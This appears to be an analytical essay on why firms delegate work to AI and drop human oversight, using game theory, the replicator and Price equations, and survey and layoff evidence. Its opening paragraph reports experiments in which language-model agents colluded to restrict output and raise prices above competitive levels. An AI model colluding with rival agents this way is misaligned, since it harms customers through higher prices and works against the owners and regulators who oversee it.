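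AI agents may not behave like Vickers's managers either. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports experiments in which agents built on language models held back production and reached prices above the competitive level when they played against each other. Lambertini and Trombetta showed that managers who value future rewards enough can sustain such collusion, giving each owner a payoff of 1/8 instead of 2/25. Owners would then benefit from both firms having delegated, while customers would pay higher prices. An analyst should therefore find out how the AI systems play before using payoffs from a model of human managers.

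### Predictions and the foresight they require

If delegation is a deliberate choice, it should change soon after expected payoffs change. Suppose the cost of AI in Falk and Tsoukalas's example doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. The saving falls to 0.40, and with ten firms the equilibrium share of tasks delegated drops from 66.5 to 36.5 per cent. Firms can adjust delegation without any of them failing first, and they may do so before the cost rises if they expect the increase.

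Rivals should also stop delegating if the payoffs change back, as long as switching is cheap. The example has a single period and no cost of rehiring, so it may understate how hard reversal is. Falk and Tsoukalas note that much investment in AI is irreversible. A firm that has paid for a new system and lost its experienced staff may keep delegating even when the payoffs are too low to have justified starting.

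Promises become more credible when the firms meet repeatedly. In Vickers's game, each owner can threaten to delegate for ever if the other delegates once. Lambertini and Trombetta calculate that this threat keeps both from delegating if they value next period's profit at least 25/81 (about 31 per cent) as much as this period's. Most businesses would easily meet that condition, but the threat works only if each owner promptly notices what the other has done. Better information can therefore preserve restraint among insurers that prefer mutual checking, but it can also end restraint, for example if Alder discovers that Birch stopped checking a year ago.

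The models require different amounts of foresight. A firm in Falk and Tsoukalas's model has to know its own savings and its small share of the lost demand. In the insurers' game with two equilibria, each board also has to predict the other's vote. Strategic delegation requires the most foresight, since an owner must work out how both firms' managers, or both AI systems, would behave under contracts that nobody has signed yet.

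Delegation at exactly the equilibrium rate is only weak evidence that firms chose deliberately, since imitation or selection under the same payoffs could have produced the same rate. Board papers written before firms delegated would be better evidence if they recorded what the directors expected to earn and what they thought their rivals would do.

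## Run the same payoffs through a selection process

The payoffs of a game can also be applied to firms that don't look ahead. Some firms never reconsider their practices and only grow or shrink, while others copy whichever rival seems to be doing well. An analyst can work out where either process leads with the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. It comes from evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when its success depends on what others do. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) note in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* that it is still the field's most widely used equation.

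### The replicator equation for two practices

Let x be the market share of insurers that have dropped human checks, so that insurers with checks have the remaining 1 − x. Let u be the payoff from leaving decisions unchecked and h the payoff from human checks. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u − h)

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Unchecked decisions gain share when u is larger than h and lose share when it is smaller. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when each practice has half the market and close to zero when one of them is rare, so a new practice spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Both payoffs may themselves depend on x.

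With more than two practices, each practice's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

### Deriving it from growth

Suppose that no insurer ever changes its practice. Let U be the number of policies at insurers without checks and H the number at insurers with checks. The first number grows at rate u and the second at rate h:

dU/dt = uU and dH/dt = hH

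The share without checks is x = U/(U + H). Differentiating this fraction gives

dx/dt = (H·dU/dt − U·dH/dt)/(U + H)² = UH(u − h)/(U + H)² = x(1 − x)(u − h)

For example, if insurers without checks grow by 5 per cent a year, insurers with checks shrink by 5 per cent, and each group has half the market, x rises at a rate of 2.5 percentage points a year.

The number of motorists may be fixed, in which case insurers can't all grow at once. *Density games* explains that biologists deal with the same problem by assuming that a variable death rate holds the total population constant. This rate is the same for everyone, so it lowers u and h equally and doesn't change the difference between them.

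Norman (2020) reached the replicator equation in a similar way in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*. He modelled consumers who trade on their beliefs about the future and never copy each other. Under certain assumptions about their preferences, the equation describes how each consumer's share of total consumption changes. The share grows whenever the consumer gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the market average.

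### Deriving it from copying

Now suppose that all insurers are the same size and none grows, shrinks or closes. From time to time, each insurer looks at a random rival. If the rival earns more, the insurer copies its practice with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

When u is larger than h, only insurers with checks have a reason to switch. They make up 1 − x of the population, the rival each one looks at has no checks with probability x, and they copy such a rival at a rate proportional to u − h. Multiplying the three gives the rate of change of x, which is again x(1 − x)(u − h) in suitable units of time. When h is larger, the insurers without checks do the copying, so x falls and the same formula gives a negative number.

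*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists two other copying rules that produce the replicator equation. Under one, a firm decides whether to copy a rival based only on how well the rival is doing, and under the other, based only on how dissatisfied it is with its own results. Some firms switch in each direction under both rules, but the net flow is still x(1 − x)(u − h).

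The difference between the two derivations matters when interpreting data on the spread of AI. An S-shaped curve that fits the replicator equation perfectly could come from an industry in which half the firms closed or from one in which every firm survived. The first would be selection as defined here, and the second would be imitation. The equation's time scale depends on how fast firms grow and shrink under selection, and on how often managers look at their rivals under imitation.

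### Resting points and Nash equilibria

A resting point is a value of x that the equation leaves unchanged. This happens when everyone uses the same practice (x = 0 or x = 1) or when both practices have the same payoff.

According to the *folk theorem of evolutionary game theory*, every Nash equilibrium is a resting point for a large population, but some resting points are not Nash equilibria. A stable resting point, meaning one that the population stays close to after a small disturbance, is a Nash equilibrium. If every practice is in use at the start and the population eventually settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund return to this connection repeatedly in their survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, but they warn that studying equilibria alone is not enough, partly because some populations never settle.

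The insurers' prisoner's dilemma can illustrate selection if many insurers each compete with one random rival and earn the profits in Alder and Birch's first table. Let x be the share of insurers without checks. An insurer with checks earns 10 against a rival with checks and 5 against one without, so its average profit is h = 10 − 5x. An insurer without checks earns 12 or 7, so its average profit is u = 12 − 5x, which is 2 more than h for any value of x.

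If every insurer has checks, x is zero and stays there. This is a resting point but not a Nash equilibrium, since any insurer would gain by dropping its checks. Once a few insurers have done so, x rises towards 1, the Nash equilibrium. Selection and deliberate choice therefore lead to the same outcome. Average profit falls from 10 to 7 as x rises, even though the more profitable practice gains share throughout.

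### When dominated practices die out

In this example human checks are strictly dominated, because dropping them always gives a higher payoff. The ratio of insurers without checks to insurers with them, x/(1 − x), grows at a percentage rate of u − h. Since that difference never falls below 2, the ratio increases without limit and the share of insurers with checks shrinks towards zero. The same reasoning applies with any number of practices, as long as every practice is in use at the start. It also applies to any copying rule under which practices with higher payoffs always grow faster in percentage terms.

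Many economists took such results as support for the idea that unthinking firms end up behaving like rational ones. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) argued in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that this support is fragile. They studied firms or people who switch towards options with higher payoffs but can also take up an option that nobody is using. They proved that for every process that meets four mild conditions, there is some game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives.

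One of their examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. The population never settles, because when one move becomes common, the move that beats it does better. Hofbauer and Sandholm then added a "twin" of scissors with identical payoffs. Whenever scissors did well, players switched to both, until the two were equally common. They then lowered the twin's payoff slightly, so that scissors strictly dominated it. The cycle continued, and the twin's share repeatedly rose above a sixth of the population.

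The twin survives only because the population never settles. If it did, payoffs would become fixed and players would abandon the twin permanently. With two practices in a single population, x can only rise or fall, so this kind of cycle can't occur. A cycle becomes possible if insurers choose among several combinations of AI and human checks, each of which does well against some of the others.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat found that dominated practices can survive, even when firms have only two to choose from, if firms copy in a way that favours rare ones. Suppose an insurer looks at three rivals, lists the practices it sees, and picks one at random to consider. It will pick a practice that 10 per cent of insurers use about 13.6 per cent of the time. Suppose also that human checks are less profitable, so that for every ten insurers that would adopt unchecked decisions after considering them,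 only nine would adopt checks after considering those. Under these assumptions, the share of insurers with checks settles at about 39 per cent, whereas it would fall to zero if each insurer looked at just one rival.

Copying can favour common practices too. If managers mostly do what the majority does, either human checks or unchecked AI could remain standard long after becoming unprofitable. We therefore can't be sure from the payoffs alone that imitation will remove the worse practice. The effect of growth is more predictable, because a firm that persistently grows more slowly than its rivals loses market share regardless of which practices managers notice.

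### Small markets and relative profit

The folk theorem assumes a population so large that no firm noticeably affects the others' payoffs. But many industries have only a few large firms, where a firm can gain share by doing something that reduces its own profit if it reduces its rivals' profits more.

Schaffer (1989) called this "spiteful" behaviour in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* and used it against Friedman's claim that surviving firms will be those that maximise profits. He showed that when firms have market power, a spiteful firm may be less likely to survive than if it maximised profits, but still more likely to survive than its competitors.

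In Vickers's example, where the price is 1 − Q, two firms without managers each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. If one raises its output to 1/2, the price falls to 1/6, and that firm earns 1/12 while the other earns 1/18. Both earn less than before, but the firm that expanded earns more than its rival. A manager who copies the more profitable firm will expand as well, and the price will fall to zero.

Vega-Redondo (1997) proved a general version of this result in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. Identical firms that choose quantities by copying the most successful among them, and occasionally experiment, end up producing as much as they would under perfect competition. Schipper extended the result in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* to a wider class of games in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and a total or average for the whole group. The practice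 that prevails is the one a firm would choose if it treated that total or average as beyond its control.

The automation model of Falk and Tsoukalas has this structure, because each firm's profit depends on its own rate of automation αᵢ and the industry average ᾱ. They did not study selection, so the figures that follow are an original calculation from their profit function. Subtracting one firm's profit from another's gives

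πᵢ − πⱼ = L[(sαᵢ − kαᵢ²/2) − (sαⱼ − kαⱼ²/2)]

The lost consumer spending, ℓᾱ, cancels out because both firms bear the same amount. The firm closest to α = s/k therefore earns the highest profit. This is the rate a firm would choose if automation did not reduce spending.

In the earlier example, s was 0.70, ℓ was 0.35 and k was 1. Two firms that maximise profits each automate 52.5 per cent of their tasks and gain 0.046 per task compared with no automation. If one of them moves to 70 per cent, its own gain falls to 0.031, but its rival's falls further, to 0.015. If the rival follows or is replaced by a firm that also automates 70 per cent, both firms' gains fall to zero.

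The contrast is sharper when AI saves very little. Falk and Tsoukalas show that firms choose to automate only if there are more than ℓ/s of them. With s at 0.10 and ℓ still at 0.35, this threshold is 3.5, so two firms that choose deliberately will not automate. Suppose one firm automates 10 per cent of its tasks anyway, perhaps because its chief executive likes new technology. It loses 0.0125 per task, but its rival loses 0.0175, so the firm that made the mistake gains share. If both firms end up automating 10 per cent, each loses 0.03 per task.

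| Saving per task (s) | Number of firms | Rate that firms choose | Rate that gives the highest relative profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.665 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 |

The gap between the last two columns shrinks as the number of firms grows, because each firm then bears less of the loss it causes. With a hundred firms, an analyst could hardly tell the two rates apart.

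The calculation assumes that relative profit determines which firm grows. This is plausible if firms compete for a fixed number of customers and spend their profits on winning them, or if managers copy the industry's most profitable firm. It is less plausible if investors can move their money to another industry, because they then care about absolute profit too. The calculation also assumes that both firms stay solvent. If each would earn 0.10 per task without AI, the firm that automates earns 0.0875 and its rival 0.0825, so both stay solvent. If each would earn only 0.01 without AI, both would make a loss after the one firm automates.

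In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) found that Vega-Redondo's result also fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. In the long run, the firms then spend some time at every outcome in which they all do the same thing. But when the researchers tested this with people in a laboratory, Vega-Redondo's prediction of perfect competition still described the market well.

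Directors who anticipate a scandal that would make customers distrust all insurers equally have a reason to keep some checks, because their own firm would bear part of the damage. Under selection, this shared damage doesn't matter unless it is large enough to close firms. If each insurer instead bears the cost of its own scandals, that cost lowers its relative profit, and selection works against careless firms.

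In an industry with two or three firms, delegation beyond the profitable level may therefore be a sign of selection or imitation, but directors whose bonuses depend on outperforming a rival might also choose that rate deliberately.

### Coordination and the starting point

Selection and choice can also differ when a game has more than one Nash equilibrium. Suppose that a firm's payoffs are as follows:

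| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival delegates without oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps oversight** | 4 | 1 |
| **Firm delegates without oversight** | 3 | 2 |

Each firm does best by matching its rival, so there is one equilibrium in which everyone keeps oversight and another in which nobody does. All firms prefer the first.

In a large population where a share x delegates without oversight, firms with oversight earn 4 − 3x on average and the others earn 3 − x. The replicator equation becomes

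dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

Oversight spreads if fewer than half of firms delegate without it at the start, and disappears if more than half do. When 40 per cent delegate without oversight, firms with oversight earn 2.8 and the others earn 2.6. At 60 per cent, they earn 2.2 and 2.4 respectively. An even split is also an equilibrium, but any small disturbance moves the population away from it.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the insurers' game with the supervisor's £3 million fine, an insurer without checks earns 9 against a rival with checks and 7 against one without. Checks then survive only if fewer than a third of insurers have dropped them. So two countries with the same fine could end up with opposite practices if one introduced it a few years later.

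Once every firm delegates without oversight, selection cannot restore oversight. A firm that restores it alone earns 1 instead of 2 and loses share, even though each firm would earn 4 if they all restored it together. Directors who choose deliberately can do this by promising each other to restore oversight on the same date.

With these payoffs, however, words alone may not make the promise believable. A firm that secretly plans to continue without oversight also wants its rival to restore oversight, because the firm would then earn 3 instead of 2. Honest and dishonest firms therefore both have a reason to make the promise. Hiring examiners on long contracts would be more convincing than issuing a press release.

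*The partial adoption trap* (2026) applies the replicator equation to a coordination problem in which the better outcome involves more AI. Doctors can reorganise their work around a medical AI tool or adopt it only partly. Reorganising is hard for the first few but gets easier once enough of the clinic has done it. In the model, doctors watch how colleagues get on with the tool and adjust their own approach, so a practice can spread or get stuck through imitation, without any clinic having to close.

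### Practices that nobody uses

The replicator equation incorporates Alchian's point that selection acts only on practices somebody has tried, because x(1 − x) is zero when everyone does the same thing. A director who can work out the consequences of dropping the checks doesn't need an example to follow and may be the first to drop them.

This difference matters even more when the payoffs reverse. Suppose no insurer checks claims any longer, and courts then begin to award damages for wrong decisions large enough to make checks profitable. Directors who read the judgments could bring checks back. Selection alone would change nothing, because no insurer with checks would be left to grow. If one insurer in a hundred had kept its examiners, checks would spread again as that insurer grew.

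In the equation, a losing practice becomes rarer but never disappears, so some variety always remains. A real industry has a finite number of firms, and the last one with human checks may close, which would end the practice in that industry.

Models often add a little experimentation so that a practice that has died out can return, although this may take a long time if experiments are rare. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) derives its replicator equation by assuming that people usually copy someone who is better off but sometimes switch at random. In this model, the payoff from working without AI also depends on a person's own skill, so two people who avoid AI may have different reasons to start using it.

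The result that dominated practices die out can also fail when people experiment. Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem covers people who nearly always copy successful rivals and only occasionally try something for themselves. However rarely they experiment, there are games in which a dominated practice persists.

### Recent models of AI use

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI, but most of them are about people who use AI rather than competing firms. The difference matters because a person who loses out by checking an AI's work does not usually go out of business.

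*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the choice between verifying AI output and accepting it unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user saves effort by accepting the output, but errors accumulate and people lose the ability to notice them. Hila expects that once most users have stopped verifying, those who would prefer to continue will stop too, because verifying puts them at a disadvantage. He calls this delegation lock-in. He also describes a more hopeful outcome in which a minority of careful users persists.

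Hila discusses the replicator equation but doesn't solve one for this game. If all users have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, verifying is strictly dominated, so the careful minority dies out under that equation. The minority can persist only if some users value accuracy enough to have different payoffs, or refuse to switch whatever the payoffs are. Hila does assume that users differ in this way, but his payoff table leaves out these differences in character.

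*Trust or Check?* (2026) models AI users and AI creators as separate populations, each with its own replicator equation. Users can trust an AI system or pay to monitor it, and creators can make it safe or unsafe. Adoption falls as monitoring becomes more expensive. Creators have a robust incentive to make safe systems only if users can afford to monitor them and the penalties for unsafe behaviour are substantial. The model assumes that both populations are infinitely large and that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. A market with three AI developers doesn't fit these assumptions, and relative profit could matter a great deal there.

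In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), AI that replaces people's work takes over from AI that complements it when selection acts on individuals.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider field and proposes the evolution of delegation to AI as a research topic, but does not offer a solved model of it. Some of the evidence it collects shows how selection and choice could lead to different outcomes. In one set of experiments, groups of people had to reach a shared target or risk losing their money. Groups that left the decisions to artificial agents succeeded more often, and an evolutionary model of the same game also favoured delegation in the long run. But most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves, which Han and colleagues suggest may be because some players gained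 much more than others. If success determined which groups survived, delegation would spread even though many participants would choose to make the decisions themselves.

Harré's model, which applies the replicator equation to the sets of rules firms use to govern people and AI systems working together, comes closest to selection among organisations. A set of rules spreads according to a weighted sum of how well the people do, how well the AI systems do, and how closely their results move together. Monitoring costs count against a set of rules, but more elaborate oversight can still have higher fitness if it improves cooperation. Whether oversight survives therefore depends on the weights. To apply the model to a real industry, an analyst would first have to estimate how much each of the three terms contributes to a firm's growth.

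## Separate the replacement of firms from change inside firms

Selection and imitation can both produce an S-shaped curve, so an analyst who knows only how many insurers have dropped human checks each year can't tell which produced it. To find out, the analyst needs records of individual firms.

### What an adoption curve can reveal

Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, examined how much can be inferred from the shape of an adoption curve when potential adopters differ. If people adopt after a delay, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, however much their delays vary. If they adopt after contact with an earlier adopter, adoption can't speed up once half the population has adopted. It can still speed up at that stage if people wait until enough others have adopted, or until they have seen enough evidence that the innovation works.

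These differences are hard to see. Young plotted two curves that look almost the same, but contact with earlier adopters could have produced only one of them. He wrote that this kind of analysis is "not an identification strategy" and is no substitute for good data on individuals.

Young's most sensitive measure is the speed of adoption divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share that has adopted. Under the replicator equation with fixed payoffs, this measure stays constant whether firms grow or copy each other, so it can't distinguish growth from copying either.

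Changes in survey wording can also distort real adoption curves. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so some of the apparent growth around that date may come from the new wording.

### The Price equation

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection among its members and a part due to change within them. George Price published it in the early 1970s for use in genetics, but it applies to any population whose members an analyst can follow from one date to another. The derivation below follows *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012).

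Suppose that firm *i* has a market share of qᵢ at the start of the year, and that people review a share zᵢ of its decisions. The industry's average oversight is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ. Let wᵢ be the firm's size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start, and let w̄ be the average of wᵢ, weighted by market share. The firm's new market share is then qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. If its new level of oversight is zᵢ′, the industry average has changed by

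Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of market share moving between firms, with each firm's oversight held at its old level. The second is the effect of firms changing their own oversight. Replacing qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ/w̄ gives the usual form of the equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here E is an average weighted by initial market shares, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if firms with more oversight tend to grow more slowly.

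### A worked example

In a market of ten equal-sized firms, five review every decision and grow by 2 per cent in a year, while the other five review none and grow by 10 per cent. Average growth is 6 per cent, so the combined market share of the five firms that review decisions falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.02/1.06 = 0.481. If no firm changes its practice, average oversight, weighted by market share, falls by the same amount.

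If the five firms with oversight also stop reviewing a fifth of their decisions, average oversight falls to 0.481 × 0.8 = 0.385.

| Source of the change | Calculation | Change in average oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Market share moving between firms | (0.481 − 0.500) × 1 | −0.019 |
| Firms reducing their own oversight | 0.481 × (−0.2) | −0.096 |
| Total | | −0.115 |

About 84 per cent of the fall happened inside firms, even though one group grew five times as fast as the other.

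The exact percentage depends on which market shares are used to weight each firm's change. The calculation above uses shares at the end of the year. Frank also gives a version that uses shares at the start, which would put 87 per cent of the fall inside firms. Using the average of the two shares gives 85 per cent. The choice matters more when market shares and practices both change a lot, so an analyst should state which version they used.

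A firm that closes has a w of zero, so its closure counts as selection. If one of the five firms with oversight had closed and no firm had changed its practice, average oversight would have fallen to 0.426. That drop is nearly four times the one caused by the difference in growth alone, so data that omit closures can badly understate selection.

New firms need a third term because they have no earlier level of oversight to compare with. Frank gives a simple version of an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith. If the five firms reduce their oversight by a fifth as before, and start-ups with no oversight have 5 per cent of the market by the end of the year, average oversight falls to 0.366. Change inside existing firms accounts for 68 per cent of the fall, new firms for 19 per cent, and differences in growth among existing firms for 13 per cent.

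### What the equation can't establish

The equation covers one period. An analyst can't use this year's result to calculate next year's, because firms' growth rates may change and firms may change their practices again. For instance, the firms with oversight might by then have lost all the customers who care only about price and kept the ones who want human checks.

The equation also does not identify causes. Frank calls it a mathematical tautology because it holds for any set of numbers. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield concluded that "nothing is achieved in reality" by using it. Frank replies that mathematics consists of such equivalences and that some of them are useful. The equation is still useful for judging a case of delegation because it shows where the change occurred.

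Suppose the five firms with oversight are also the five oldest. The covariance is the same whether their reviewers or their age slowed them down. In a sample where some old firms have no reviewers and some young firms do, an analyst can estimate the two effects separately with a regression, which Frank describes as a natural extension of the equation.

The part inside firms also needs interpretation because it can have several causes, including deliberate choice, imitation, legal orders and software updates from a shared supplier. It may also include responses to the threat of selection. If Alder had dropped its checks because customers were leaving, the change would have counted as internal even though competition caused it.

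Some change inside a firm may come from a shift in the relative size of its departments. An insurer that reviews motor claims but not travel claims will have less oversight on average if its travel business grows faster, even if neither department changes its practice. Applying the Price equation again within each firm separates this shift from changes within departments. Harré gives such an equation for organisations that use AI, with separate terms for people and AI systems.

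### Evidence from manufacturing

Economists have long used similar accounting to study productivity. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) applied it to 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly for 2000 to 2007. The study measured how much of each industry's productivity growth came from firms becoming more productive and how much came from workers moving to firms that were already more productive.

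Change within firms contributed much more to productivity growth than shifts in share between firms in all four countries. The median contribution of these shifts was 10 per cent in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in the United Kingdom and −1 per cent in Germany, where the negative figure means that less productive firms gained share. Results for individual industries varied widely. In textiles, the shifts contributed 57 per cent in France, but their contribution was negative in the other three countries.

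Dosi and colleagues also tested directly whether more productive firms grow faster. In the median industry, productivity accounted for between 14 and 19 per cent of the variance in sales growth, depending on the country. Almost all of this came from recent changes in a firm's productivity, and hardly any from having been more productive than competitors for years.

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues found an even weaker link in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, an earlier study of French and Italian manufacturers. They estimated that relative productivity explained roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the variance in growth. The figure is lower partly because their method attributed lasting differences in productivity to unobserved features of each firm. They also found that efficient firms stayed more profitable than others without growing much faster. A less efficient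 insurer might therefore keep its examiners for a long time, as Alchian would have expected.

These findings are a reason to doubt that a cost advantage from AI will quickly move customers to the firms that delegate most, but the evidence is indirect. Productivity is a different trait from oversight, and AI may create larger cost differences than those between manufacturers in the 2000s. Dosi and colleagues also couldn't distinguish firms that closed from firms with missing data, so their results leave out entry and exit.

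### The case for replacement

Sociologists who study organisational ecology expect industries to change mainly through the entry and exit of firms. Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded this approach in 1977 with *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. They argued that theorists had overrated how well organisations adapt. They said that existing equipment, internal politics and habits make it hard for an organisation to change. Much of the change in an industry therefore comes from new kinds of organisation replacing old ones.

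In 1984 they added that selection favours this inertia. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions, which requires stable routines. An organisation that changes its core features, such as its forms of authority or its main technology, loses some of that reliability, and for a while it is more likely to fail, much like a new firm. The theory allows that less central features are easier to change.

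Whether human oversight is a core feature of a firm therefore matters. An insurer could probably dismiss its claims examiners without becoming a different kind of business. The same change might be much more dangerous for a hospital or an audit firm, whose clients pay for professional judgement, so delegation in those fields would probably come from start-ups.

The spread of computers offers some support for the ecologists. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses US census data to compare older and newer firms. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of about a million. By 1998, firms that had entered since 1978 held 42 per cent of payroll employment. In industries more exposed to automation patents, existing firms had already lost ground by 1982, but the estimates of new firms'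 later gains there are too imprecise to be sure of.

So new firms can transform an economy over twenty years even if reallocation among existing manufacturers is small. But employment is a poor measure of firms' practices. The older firms still had 58 per cent of employment in 1998, and many of them had also bought computers.

Esposito and Zhang looked for the same pattern with AI and did not find it. Up to the first quarter of 2026, job flows in industries more exposed to language models looked no different, at either existing or new firms. They caution that their model predicts this result while AI spreads gradually, but that they would also see it if AI had no effect on employment.

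### AI adoption inside existing firms

Recent surveys suggest that AI has spread mainly through existing firms changing what they do. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 US businesses, around a tenth of those the Census Bureau asked. About 18 per cent used AI in a business function. Two thirds of these firms used it only to assist with tasks, and most firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a few. Only 2 per cent of firms had reduced employment because of AI.

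*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that adoption among the large companies in the S&P 500 index has more than quadrupled from 5 per cent in 2022. Differences in growth between adopters and other firms could hardly explain such a rise. For growth alone to raise adopters' share of a market from 5 to 20 per cent in four years, their combined size relative to all other firms would have to rise by almost half every year.

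Firms also seem to plan adoption in advance. At the start of 2025, around 9 per cent of US firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of businesses were using AI, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. These totals can't confirm that the firms that planned to adopt AI were the ones that did.

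Some evidence suggests that selection could become more important. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI and that younger and more productive firms used it more. If those firms outgrow the rest, their practices will account for a larger share of business activity. But nine in ten executives report no effect on employment or productivity so far, so AI has given most firms little advantage over their rivals.

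These figures measure AI use but not human oversight, and a firm can adopt AI while still having people review everything it produces. A proper test would require each firm's market share, and the share of its AI decisions that people review, at two dates. The data would have to include firms that entered or closed in between. A supervisor that already collects premium data from insurers could collect most of this data by adding a question about human review.

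### The layoffs at Block

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its about 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026).

Dorsey's reasoning for cutting 4,000 jobs at Block was that of a deliberate choice by a firm that was not failing. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* reports that he called 2025 a strong year and predicted that other companies would do the same. Briefly's *Jack Dorsey shrinks Block to 'intelligencenative' model, cutting 4,000 jobs* quotes him as preferring to act "on our own terms than be forced into it reactively".

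The layoffs may have had other causes. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a smaller round of cuts. We can't tell from Dorsey's letter alone how many of the 4,000 jobs would have gone without AI. It is also unclear how many of the laid-off employees had been reviewing AI decisions, so the layoffs show change inside a firm but do not measure a loss of oversight.

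Block's case may also encourage imitation. Its shares rose more than 20 per cent before the market opened the next day. Other chief executives could see that reward long before anyone knew how well Block would work with fewer people. In August, Dorsey said that Block was releasing products faster and that other businesses could replicate the strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

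### Firms that brought people back

Some firms have reversed their cuts. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes two examples. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI quality-control tools had performed worse than expected. Hiring managers in finance, law and healthcare told the recruitment firm Robert Half that they had refilled jobs partly because the work needed human oversight.

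In a Price decomposition, these reversals would count as an increase in oversight from change inside firms. They also suggest that Alchian was too pessimistic about firms learning from their own trials, at least when the results are as visible as unhappy customers or faulty cars.

How often firms rehire after replacing workers with AI is unknown. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of American and British workers have encountered people returning after AI displaced them. Many workers can encounter the same case, so this figure does not mean that half of firms have rehired workers they had replaced with AI. Reports of rehiring also exclude firms that did not survive the mistake.

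### Choice or imitation

Once an analyst knows that most of the change happened inside firms, the next task is to find out why firms changed. Imitation itself comes in two forms. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) distinguishes firms that copy whatever is common among their peers from firms that copy peers who are visibly succeeding. The three explanations predict different evidence:

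| Evidence | Deliberate choice | Copying successful rivals | Copying common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after costs or rules change, perhaps before any rival moves | After a rival reports good results | After many rivals have adopted, whatever their results |
| Board papers | Estimates of the firm's own savings and of how rivals will respond | A rival's results, with little about the firm's own costs | Surveys of what others in the industry do |
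| A future rule announced in advance | Changes before the rule takes effect | Changes after a rival has done well under the rule | Changes after most rivals have changed |

The timing of adoption is most informative when early results are bad. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that profits at companies that integrate AI deeply follow a "J-curve", dipping before they improve. A firm that adopts AI while its rivals are still in the dip can't be copying their success, but it may be acting on a forecast or doing what other firms do. The same is true of many firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, whose executives saw little effect from AI over the past three years but expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

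Simultaneous adoption is harder to interpret, because a sharp fall in the price of AI may lead every insurer to recalculate and drop its examiners in the same quarter without looking at the others. Comparing insurers that stood to save different amounts can help. Those with the most to save should move first if the choice is deliberate, whereas if insurers are imitating each other, the order should depend more on whom each one watches.

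Alder's board is choosing deliberately, not imitating, if it reads about Birch's good year and works out whether Alder would save as much before voting. Board papers can show whether anyone made that estimate, though papers written after the decision may only justify it. They can also show motives unrelated to rivals, such as the need to justify past spending on AI. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that need as a reason for reorganising.

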